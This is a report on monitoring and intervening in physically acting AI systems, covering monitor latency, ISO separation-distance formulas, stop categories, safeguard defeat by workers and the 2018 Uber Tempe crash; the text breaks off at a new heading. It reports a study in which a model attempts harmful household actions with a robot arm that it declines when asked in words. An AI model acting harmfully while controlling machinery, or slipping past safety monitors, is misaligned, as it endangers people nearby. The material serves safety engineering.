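# Overseeing AI systems that act physically: detecting danger and intervening before someone is hurt

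## Why checking a robot differs from checking text

Runtime oversight means watching an AI system while it works and intervening when something goes wrong. The program or device that does the watching is called a runtime monitor. A chatbot's monitor checks only words, but the monitor for a robot arm, driverless car or computer-controlled aircraft has to check motion, and a moving machine can injure a person within a second or two. Factory engineers have dealt with this danger for decades by fencing machines off and fitting sensors that stop the motors when somebody comes too close. AI companies developed their methods for text, where a delay of a second or two hardly matters. Both approaches apply to a robot that runs on an AI model, but some practices developed for text do not work for robots.

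### How providers check text

The simplest method is to hold the text back until a check has finished. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), a page of instructions for Amazon's cloud service, describes two settings for developers. By default, the filter scans each piece of an answer before releasing it, so the user waits a little longer. In the other setting, the user sees each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background, so a harmful sentence may be on the screen for a moment before the filter blocks whatever follows it.

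The filter is often a second model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for Anthropic's Claude models, in which a very small classifier monitors every exchange while the answer is being generated and a larger classifier forms the second stage. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that updates the probability of harm after every word fragment, reading the text only once. OpenAI has a slower model that reasons about a written policy. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what that model should assess, and sometimes runs it alongside the conversation so that the user does not have to wait.

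With text, people also have time to intervene. A reviewer can read a suspicious conversation the next morning, and the provider can then delete the answer, correct it or close the account.

All of this assumes that little happens while the check runs, or that someone can fix it afterwards. That assumption doesn't fully hold even for text, since a reader who has copied a recipe for a poison keeps it. But a harmful sentence does no bodily harm until a person acts on it, so a late correction still has some value before then.

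### What a learned policy is

Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a controller that turns sensor readings into movements and whose behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by an engineer. Someone who learned to iron shirts only by watching videos is in a similar position, since they may iron very well but have no idea what to do when a toddler grabs the cord.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned policy that also takes instructions in words. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write such a policy as

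$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

This is the probability of each possible movement $a_t$, given the instruction $l$ and everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$, usually camera images and joint positions). Most developers train these models on recorded demonstrations, adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. This objective has no term for safety, so the model learns safe behaviour only to the extent that the demonstrators behaved safely in similar situations. The demonstrations offer little guidance in unfamiliar conditions, which are inputs or situations unlike the training data. Engineers also call these "out-of-distribution".

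Many policies also output a chunk of future movements from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother but commits the robot to those movements. If a policy predicts 25 movements and the arm carries them out at 50 per second, the arm moves for half a second based on a single observation.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) introduces a dataset of scenes in which a robot could injure someone, and reports that four models (π0, π0.5, π0-FAST and DeFi) produced movement in 100% of the scenes where holding still was correct. The criterion is strict and counts any value above 0.01 in the first six dimensions of the output, at any predicted moment, as unsafe, so a slight movement counts the same as a large one. Safety training reduced the rate for another model, WoG, from 98.92% to 9.67%, which still leaves roughly one scene in ten for something outside the policy to catch.

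### What breaks when the output is motion

Holding output back until it has been checked works badly for a machine that is already moving. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains the difference by describing robotics as a closed loop, in which perception leads to a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action changes the surroundings, producing new observations. Text stays the same while it is being checked, but an arm travelling at one metre per second moves a metre during a one-second check, so the verdict applies to a scene that has already changed.

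No one can take back an injury, either. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that purely virtual systems can also do harm, though not directly in the physical world. They cite several reports of rising injuries in industry after AI-controlled robots were introduced. Vijay Kumar, a roboticist quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says that today's AI comes "with guardrails designed for pixels, not physics".

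Refusals also have different consequences. A chatbot that wrongly refuses to answer annoys the user, who then rephrases the question, but a robot that refuses to continue while helping an old man out of his chair leaves him half standing. Alexander Robey, who worked with Kumar on the research behind the Penn article, says in the article that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. A robot in a kitchen faces a wider range of risks. Robey's colleague George Pappas gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand, even though the movement may be nearly the same.

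The check's own computing time is also part of the danger. Li and colleagues call this the safety-latency trade-off. A slow check lowers the rate at which the robot can correct its motion, and so can bring about the very collision it was there to prevent. They describe designs that split the work between two loops. A fast loop runs about 100 times a second and handles geometry. Given a movement $u$ that the policy proposes, it computes

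$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in \Omega_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a - u \rVert^2$$

or in words, the movement closest to the proposed one that stays inside a set $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ of safe movements. A slow loop, running about once a second, uses large models to judge what is going on in the scene.

Neither loop can replace the other. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a physical filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a given context, while a model that can infer it lacks the real-time control to prevent a collision. Faster models will not close this gap completely, because much of the delay does not come from computing, and how far they will narrow it is an open question.

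### Time to harm and total response time

Time to harm is the time from the moment a dangerous situation begins to the moment a person suffers an injury if nothing changes. Total response time starts at the same moment and runs to the end of the dangerous motion. It is a sum:

$$T_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{sensing}} + t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{transmission}} + t_{\text{stopping}}$$

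The basic condition for any check on a moving machine is that the longest possible response is shorter than the shortest possible time to harm:

$$\max T_{\text{response}} < \min T_{\text{harm}}$$

Other industries have long had names for this available time. In chemical plants it is the "process safety time", and EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, an entry from an association of industrial equipment users, states that the safety system should be quick enough under worst-case conditions. Car makers call it the "fault tolerant time interval". *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), following the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, defines this as the minimum time from a fault in the electronics to a possible hazardous event.

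For example, a robot arm might move at 1 metre per second towards a person who is one metre away and walking towards it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives 1.6 metres per second as the standard walking speed. The gap then closes at 2.6 metres per second, so the time to harm is about 385 milliseconds.

Now suppose the response takes typical times. A camera takes 30 pictures a second, so up to 33 milliseconds can pass before it captures the person stepping forward. Software needs 60 milliseconds to find the person in the picture and 10 to determine that the arm must stop. The command takes 20 milliseconds to reach the motors. Because of its momentum, the arm needs another 250 to stop. The total is 373 milliseconds, so the arm stops with 12 to spare. Braking takes two thirds of that time, and a faster computer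 would not shorten it.

If a large model that assesses the scene once a second replaces the detection software, the arm hits the person long before the model produces a result. If the danger begins just after the camera captures an image for the model, nearly two seconds can pass before the motors receive any command.

A monitor's average response time can look safe even when its slowest response comes too late to prevent an injury. Suppose harm occurs within half a second, and a monitor answers in 0.3 seconds 99 times and in 2 seconds the hundredth time. Its average is 0.32 seconds, but somebody gets hurt the hundredth time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard ISO 13855 on where to place protective devices, therefore defines response time as a maximum. Pilz explains that engineers who measure the overall response time take the highest of ten measurements. Ten may well be enough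 for a mechanical brake, which behaves much the same each time. For a large model on a busy computer, ten measurements are unlikely to include the rare long delay, which is the main concern.

ISO measures response time from the moment the sensor trips. This suits a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, because the designer knows where the beams are and can place them far enough from the machine (the separation distance). It suits a learned policy less well, because if the policy has mistaken a hand for a cloth, the danger began before any sensor tripped. Total response time, as defined above, includes the time before the danger was detected.

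This interval may be hard to measure. A note on process plants published by InstMC, the British professional body for measurement and control, counts from the trip point because the initiating event "may be indeterminate". The end of the interval is uncertain too, and *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* criticises the car industry for using subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

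One way to handle such uncertainty is to allow spare time. The InstMC note cites a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the available time, and then asks what that rule is based on. The arm in the example would be far from meeting it.

### Stopping, and what counts as safe

A monitor only signals danger. The machine then responds with its fallback, which the designers define in advance for when normal operation is no longer safe. Traffic lights that flash amber after their controller breaks down are one example. A fallback is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. A lawnmower is in a safe state when its blade has stopped, and a car usually is when it is standing still, unless it is somewhere dangerous such as a railway crossing.

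For machines that can simply stop, the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. The robot-arm maker Universal Robots uses them as follows.

| Stop category | What happens | Everyday counterpart | Use on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Pulling the plug on a food mixer | A safety limit exceeded, or a fault |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then power goes off | Braking to a halt and switching off the engine | Emergency stop |
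| 2 | The machine brakes and holds its position with power on | Waiting at a red light with the engine running | Protective stop |

A protective stop is an automatic stop triggered by a safety device. Work can resume afterward, so it makes sense to keep the power on.

Category 0 is often not the safest of the three stop categories, even though it sounds like it. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes it as an uncontrolled stop in which every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. Other machines coast to a stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from an industrial product manual, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation until the axis has stopped moving. The category specifies what happens to the power but not how long the stop takes, so $t_{\text{stopping}}$ has to be measured or calculated for the actual machine and load.

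Someone also has to know how often the stop itself will fail. A function is safety-rated if its maker has built and verified it to a stated reliability. In a lift, the software that decides which floor comes next need not meet any such standard, but the device that grips the rails when the cabin falls too fast must. For machine controls the usual yardstick is ISO 13849, which grades safety functions from performance level a to performance level e by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for robots, means a probability between one in ten million and one in a million. At the worse end that is one dangerous failure in about 114 years of uninterrupted running. Universal Robots reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified all of the arm's safety functions to level d with a "Category 3" structure, meaning that no single fault disables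 the function. (These categories have nothing to do with the stop categories.)

A learned monitor probably could not earn such a rating at present. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that under the 2023 edition of the standard, designers must define each safety function in detail before they develop it. They can do that for "stop when anything enters this zone", but hardly for "notice when the scene looks wrong". But a performance level only covers whether the function works when needed, not dangers that nobody wrote down. A safety-rated scanner will reliably stop the arm when a leg enters its zone, but it responds the same way whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife.

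### The price of false alarms

A false alarm is a warning or an intervention when there was no danger. When there are too many, people disable the alarm, as they do with a smoke alarm above a toaster. This is a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots because a robot's monitor has to make judgments much more often. The text filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses one request in 2,000. Suppose that all of those refusals were mistakes, and that a robot monitor made ten judgments a second with the same error rate. It would wrongly stop the robot every 200 seconds, or 18 times an hour. In practice there would be fewer separate stops, because one odd shadow can cause errors in many consecutive images, but there would still be too many for a working day.

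One way to avoid false alarms is to wait before intervening. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a magazine for refinery engineers, describes a steam plant where a delay before the shutdown gives the control system a chance to recover from a milder failure by itself. The delay uses up part of the time left before harm occurs. A steam plant can have enough time for that, but the arm in the example had 12 milliseconds.

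False alarms can also create danger. Li and colleagues describe how repeated small corrections from a cautious filter may push a robot into positions that its training data never covered, where its policy is less reliable.

### What slow checks are still good for

A check made before the robot starts moving is not under time pressure and can take ten seconds. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, shows how useful such a check can be. He let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, control a small robot arm on three household tasks with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife into a toy basket, and ran each task five times. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials and completed it in four, failing in the others through clumsiness. Then he gave the same model the camera pictures from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction.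 It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones that served as controls.

Extra thinking does not seem to explain the gap. The model used a median of 35 reasoning tokens (units of text) before its first movement and 39 when Grover asked the question in words alone. While it was acting, it mentioned the harm in 3 of 464 calls. Grover attributes the gap to the control loop, which prompts the model only for the next movement towards the goal, but he did not vary the loop to test this.

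With 15 trials, the true refusal rate could be as low as 80%, and the wording of each instruction made the hazard obvious. Grover also asked only about the opening pictures, so the test did not cover a child walking in halfway through.

A slow model can also write rules for a faster system to enforce. RoboGuard, a system that Li and colleagues discuss, uses a language model to turn an instruction such as "Stay away from laptop" into a formal rule that the distance between gripper and laptop must always exceed a fixed value. A geometric filter can enforce a rule like this 100 times a second without being able to recognize a laptop, as long as something else tracks the laptop's position.

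Escalation means passing a decision to a slower but more capable judge, which may be a larger model or a person. It works when there is enough time to act before harm occurs. Chemical plants rely on it when an alarm sounds and an operator must respond. Even there, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, credits the simpler kind of alarm with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most.

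Engineers can also look for danger in a robot's logs after a run. Li and colleagues describe SAFE-SMART, a method that translates safety requirements into formal rules about behaviour over time and tests recorded journeys against them. This cannot stop a collision that is about to happen, but it can find a run in which the robot passed ten centimetres from somebody's head and nobody noticed. The engineers can then change the policy or move the protective zone before the next shift.

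## A robot arm without a fence: calculating the safe distance

A fence protects people from a robot arm without having to detect them. If a factory removes the fence, a sensor must detect an approaching person early enough for the arm to stop before that person can touch it. The separation distance is the smallest distance from the arm at which the sensor can detect someone and still leave the arm time to stop. It depends heavily on how long the machine takes to respond, so a slower monitor requires more floor space around the arm.

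### The formula

The formula for this distance comes from ISO 13855. Pilz gives the 2024 version as

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

$S$ is the separation distance in millimetres and must be at least 100. $K$ is the person's approach speed, 1600 millimetres per second for walking and 2000 for a reaching hand or arm. (If the calculation with 2000 gives more than 500 millimetres, engineers may use 1600 instead, but the result must then be at least 500.) $T$ is the response time in seconds from the moment the sensor trips, the sum of the reaction time of the sensor and controls, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. $K \times T$ is the distance the person covers in that time.

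$D_{DS}$ allows for reaching, because a person's hand can be well ahead of their body and a sensor that detects only large objects may miss it. Engineers work out how far someone could reach over, under or through the zone and use the largest figure. $Z$ covers factors that depend on the application, such as measurement errors, misleading reflections or, on a vehicle, weakening brakes.

The two approach speeds are assumptions about how fast people move. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people worked at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, and their movements confirmed both speeds. But the speeds apply to normal movements, so someone who runs or falls towards the arm may reach it before it stops.

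### An arm under a 3D sensor

DGUV applies the formula to an industrial robot with a 3D sensor above it, which may be a camera system or a laser scanner. The sensor monitors an invisible cylinder around the arm. It also monitors a cone from the top of the cylinder up to the sensor, because a large object in the cone would hide the space beneath it. The cylinder's radius is the arm's reach plus the separation distance.

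In the example, the person walks at 1600 millimetres per second and the system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the arm, so the person covers 480 millimetres in that time. The sensor's uncertainty about the person's position, $Z_P$, adds 50 millimetres. The rest depends on the detection capability $d_e$, roughly the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably picks up. It determines how far a person can reach into the zone unnoticed, and it is also added to the distance directly, because a body part may have to be completely inside the zone before the sensor registers it.

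With a detection capability of 55 millimetres, the sensor typically notices an arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm and hand can slip through. The standard's formula for this range gives a reach of $12 \times (55 - 40) + 208 = 388$ millimetres, and the separation distance is

$$S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 \text{ mm}$$

At a resolution of 70 millimetres, the sensor may miss an entire arm, so the reach rises to 850 millimetres. The same reach applies at 200 millimetres, the coarsest resolution that still counts as safe detection of a body. The table shows DGUV's three results and the corresponding results for slower responses.

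| Detection capability | Reach | S at 0.3 s | S at 0.8 s | S at 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm | 1773 mm | 3693 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1450 mm | 2250 mm | 4170 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1580 mm | 2380 mm | 4300 mm |

Compared with a 0.3-second response, a 0.8-second response adds 800 millimetres to every distance and a two-second response adds 2720. The floor area grows faster because it depends on the square of the radius. For an arm that reaches one metre and uses the finest of the three sensors, the zone covers about 12 square metres at 0.3 seconds, 24 at 0.8 seconds and 69, the size of a small flat, at two seconds.

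A learned detector might recognise a hand that a simpler sensor would miss, which would make the zone smaller. But the step from 70 to 55 millimetres shortens the safe distance by 477 millimetres, which a person walks in 0.3 seconds. If the learned detector takes more than 0.3 seconds longer to respond, the zone ends up larger.

### When the robot moves towards the person

In DGUV's example, everywhere the arm can reach counts as dangerous all the time, so it makes no difference where the arm is or which way it is moving. This keeps the calculation simple but makes the zone large. If the zone follows the arm, or the whole robot drives around, the robot's own movement also closes the gap. For this case, according to Pilz, the 2024 edition adds a term $S_M$:

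$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + S_M + Z$$

$$S_M = v_0 T - \frac{d}{2}\, t_m^2 + \frac{a}{2}\, t_{SRP/CS}^2$$

Here $v_0$ is the machine's speed when the sensor trips, and $v_0 T$ is how far the machine would travel during the response if it didn't brake. The next term subtracts the distance saved by braking with deceleration $d$ for a time $t_m$. The last term adds the distance gained if the machine is still accelerating, at a rate $a$, while its safety controls react (the time $t_{SRP/CS}$). If a machine travels at a steady 1000 millimetres per second, its controls react in 0.1 seconds and it then brakes at 5000 millimetres per second squared for 0.2 seconds, $S_M$ is 300 minus 100, or 200 millimetres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking humanoid also reduces the gap by moving toward the person.

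Robot engineers had a formula for moving arms before this. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016, which calls the method speed and separation monitoring. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. At walking speed this is 1.6 metres per second times the sum of the two times.
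- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ is how far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties about where the person is and where the robot is.

The two formulas describe much the same thing. $S_h$ corresponds to $K \times T$, the robot's two distances correspond to $S_M$, and the remaining terms are allowances for reaching and measurement. Engineers can calculate a fixed distance once from worst-case values, or have the system recalculate it continuously from the actual speeds, which lets people come closer when the robot is moving slowly.

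The formula started as an adaptation of ISO 13855. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers at NIST, the US measurement institute, tested a draft with two laser scanners and a mannequin on a rolling platform. The draft ignored the direction of movement, so the robot stayed stopped even while a person was walking away. The draft also gave the robot no option to slow down instead of stopping. The researchers found that one person standing in front of a scanner can hide another who is approaching, a problem that extra distance doesn't solve.

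The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not address robots working alongside people, and ISO/TS 15066 filled the gap, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The second part of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes most of that specification. The separation distance is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The limits for physical contact are in an annex that ISO labels informative.

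ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether a robot is safe to work beside depends on the complete application. The same arm may carry a hot metal bolt in one factory and a box of paper tissues in another.

The new edition already has some legal weight. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU published references to it in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow it can presume they meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Directive. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the United States has adopted both parts in full as a national standard. But ISO limits the standard to industrial workplaces that keep the public out, and excludes service robots and consumer products. It therefore doesn't cover a household robot running on a VLA model, which may be harder to predict than a factory arm.

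### Workers bypass zones that obstruct them

A large zone is safe by calculation, but people have to work around it all day. In the experiment with the virtual robot, DGUV found that individuals differed widely. Cautious people kept well away from the invisible boundary, while others optimised their routes and accepted the occasional stop as long as it didn't reduce production much. A box-shaped zone led to significantly more violations than a sphere, partly because people cut its corners. A warning area in front of the zone reduced violations.

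The arm stops when someone steps into the zone, so stepping in is not dangerous in itself. But every stop delays the work, and workers who lose enough time have a reason to get around the sensor. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 of 839 people, most of them occupational safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and the rest for certain tasks. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6%. Workers usually did this where a safeguard slowed or prevented a task. The most common occasion was finding and clearing faults, which 63.3% of respondents named.

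These figures are estimates rather than counts, and they cover all kinds of machines, not only robots. They are somewhat encouraging for cells without fences, because only 14.9% of respondents reported that workers frequently or permanently defeated protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the difference to workers generally finding protective devices less of a hindrance. This advantage could disappear if a slow detector means the zone has to extend into the walkway.

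A person may be able to bypass a 3D zone without tools by crawling under it, because the zone has to end above the floor, or the sensor would register the floor as an intruder. DGUV had 43 schoolchildren aged 14 and over try to crawl underneath. 41 of them managed it with a gap of 300 millimetres, but only one did at 200 millimetres. The current edition of the standard therefore sets 200 millimetres as the limit for zones that detect only whole bodies, and allows 300 only if the risk assessment shows that this is enough.

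When the survey asked what would prevent tampering, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", including cameras that can tell people from machines. Himmelsbach and colleagues worked on such a system because existing sensors stop the arm for a driverless transport cart just as they do for a person. They used thermal cameras, which detected a person up to four metres away, and proposed a smaller separation distance for objects that aren't human. However, clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal, so the system could mistake a well-wrapped worker for a cart and apply the smaller distance.

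### Slowing down before stopping

Another way to lose less time is to slow the arm when someone approaches and stop it only when they come close. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes cells with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed when the person is beyond the warning field. Inside the warning field, its speed falls evenly as the person gets closer, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. If the protective field ends one metre from the arm and the warning field ends at three metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is two metres away.

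A slower arm also needs less room to stop. Bajrami and colleagues give the minimum radius of the protective field as

$$R \ge v\, t_r + v_h \left( t_r + \frac{v}{a_{\max}} \right) + \frac{v^2}{2\, a_{\max}} + C$$

where $v$ is the arm's speed, $v_h$ the person's walking speed, $t_r$ the reaction time before braking begins, $a_{\max}$ the strongest deceleration the arm can manage and $C$ the allowance for measurement and reaching. The arm stops in a time $v / a_{\max}$, so at half the speed it brakes for half as long, and the person walks only half as far in that time. The arm's own braking distance depends on the square of its speed and falls to a quarter.

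An arm that moves at one metre per second, reacts in 0.12 seconds and brakes at four metres per second squared needs a safe distance of 837 millimetres, leaving out $C$. At half the speed, it needs 483 millimetres, which is 42% less.

Slowing the arm helps less when the detector is slow. If the reaction takes 0.8 seconds, the same arm needs 2605 millimetres at full speed and 1911 at half speed, a reduction of only 27%. The person walks 1280 millimetres during the reaction time, whatever the arm's speed.

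Factories therefore face a trade-off. A large protective field lets the arm move fast, but people passing by keep walking into it, and the arm has to stop and restart each time. A small field causes few stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking, which is often impossible with heavy loads. Bajrami and colleagues argue that the best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is new. They recorded people's movements with a camera over several shifts, then calculated how many stops each possible field would have caused.

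The researchers proposed reducing the separation distance in one cell from 1.744 metres to 1.435. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two cells at two companies. This is a small sample, and because of non-disclosure agreements the researchers could publish only aggregated results.

The calculation itself causes some unnecessary stops. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute these to conservative assumptions, such as a constant human speed. They propose a controller that also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm will come while the arm is stopping, and limits the arm's movement accordingly. This controller can be less cautious, but it needs reliable measurements of how the person is moving, not just a signal that someone is there.

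### Making contact tolerable

A robot doesn't have to avoid people if it can bump into them without hurting them. Power and force limiting, the method based on this idea, restricts how fast the arm moves and how hard it can push, and stops the arm when it meets resistance. The method doesn't depend on detecting the person before contact, so a slow camera doesn't make it less safe.

IBF Solutions explains that there are separate limits for transient contact, where the arm pushes a body part that can move away, and quasi-static contact, where it clamps the body part, for instance a hand against a table. Both kinds of contact have limits on force, which matter most when a broad surface such as the arm itself hits someone, and on pressure, which matter most for sharp edges on a tool or workpiece.

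The limits also depend on the part of the body. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, converted them into speeds for an arm that tightens screws on an engine block. They drove the arm into a force-measuring device at five speeds, ten times each, both horizontally towards a person and vertically, as if squeezing a body part. The arm stopped once the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres. Using the stricter limits for clamping, they arrived at these maximum speeds:

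| Body region | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Skull and forehead, lower legs | 50 mm/s |
| Hands, fingers, lower arms, upper arms, chest | 100 mm/s |
| Thighs | 200 mm/s |

At 100 millimetres per second, the arm takes ten seconds to travel one metre. Its top speed in the experiment was 1600 millimetres per second. Power and force limiting therefore suits slow work at close quarters much better than carrying parts across a room.

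The speeds also apply only to the tool and the movements that Bricher and Müller tested. This is a problem for a learned policy that chooses what to pick up. If someone tests such an arm with an empty gripper and it later picks up scissors, the pressure on the skin can be many times higher at the same speed, so the earlier measurements no longer show that the speed is safe.

### Finding people with deep learning

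The two methods can work together. The arm moves fast while everyone is far away, and when someone comes near, it slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable instead of stopping. Bricher and Müller built such a system. A neural network finds the person in images from a depth camera, and the system calculates the distance between the person and the arm. If the network can also tell which body part is closest, the system can use the speed limit for that part, so the arm slows less for a thigh than for a head.

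They compared four kinds of network. Human body recognition draws a box around the person, and human body segmentation traces the person's outline. Pose estimation locates the joints, and body part segmentation outlines each body part.

The researchers measured the delay by having the robot's controller switch on a light bulb and timing how long the camera system took to detect the flash, process the image and slow the arm. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to happen twice. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the networks' estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body.

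| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked meanwhile | Depth error | Time per work cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body recognition | 370 ms | 592 mm | 399 mm | 24.84 s |
| Human body segmentation | 559 ms | 894 mm | 334 mm | 25.60 s |
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.81 s |
| Body part segmentation | 812 ms | 1299 mm | 151 mm | 22.78 s |

The same work took 26.98 seconds with a conventional laser scanner, and 35.08 seconds when the arm had no sensor and always moved at its lowest speed. The best network reduced the time by more than 15% compared with the scanner.

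It was also the slowest network. Pose estimation ran more than twice as fast, but the arm took about as long to complete each cycle with it, and the cycle times varied more. Bricher and Müller attribute the variation to the arm slowing down when part of the body was hidden and the network could not detect it. The delays would be shorter today, because the networks ran on a graphics card from 2018.

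Bricher and Müller state that theirs is not "a certified or deployable safety system". They tested one person doing one task and repeated the work cycle ten times for each method. IBF Solutions lists performance level d as the default safety rating for a protective stop, but Bricher and Müller measured delays for only 300 seconds per network, far too short to rule out rare longer delays.

The depth errors are not true upper limits either. Bricher and Müller calculated them by adding the standard deviation to the average error. If the errors were normally distributed, about one measurement in six would exceed that value. At six metres, the depth error for some body parts was more than half a metre.

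More testing and larger allowances might solve these problems, but missed detections are harder to deal with. The body recognition network failed to detect people at all in certain poses. The separation distance can compensate for late or imprecise detection, but not for a person the system never detects. A laser scanner's view can also be blocked, but the scanner reacts to anything that enters its field, so it doesn't need to recognise a person.

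The harm a missed detection can do depends on what the network controls. In Bricher and Müller's system, the arm runs at full speed unless the network detects somebody nearby, so it could hit a person the network missed at full speed. If a safety-rated scanner set the maximum speed and the network could only reduce it further, the scanner would still protect anyone the network missed. But the factory would lose most of the time saved, because the network could no longer raise the speed when the scanner's limit was lower than necessary.

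Bajrami and colleagues use their learned camera only to collect data and propose a new size for the protective field, not to control the arm. A safety engineer reviews the proposal before anyone changes the cell. If the camera makes a mistake, the proposal is worse, but the laser scanner still protects people. The two companies required this arrangement before they allowed the camera into a working cell. The researchers found no other companies willing to take part, and even these two were reluctant to change a cell that had already passed its safety tests, because any change meant a new risk assessment.

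## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a person as the last safeguard

The companies that let Bajrami and colleagues bring a learned camera into their robot cells insisted that a laser scanner go on protecting people. Uber, by contrast, switched off its Volvo test cars' built-in automatic emergency braking whenever its own self-driving software was in control. It relied on a person in the driver's seat to catch whatever the software missed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

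The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, early enough to stop. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains why neither the software nor the operator stopped the car in time.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting, and the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away when its radar first detected her. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

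| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
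| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It could still have recognised her as a hazard from her steady movement towards the car's lane. But NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so each change left the woman with no history of movement. The designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

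At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. No sensor had failed, but the software took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact to recognise the danger.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

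### The second without braking

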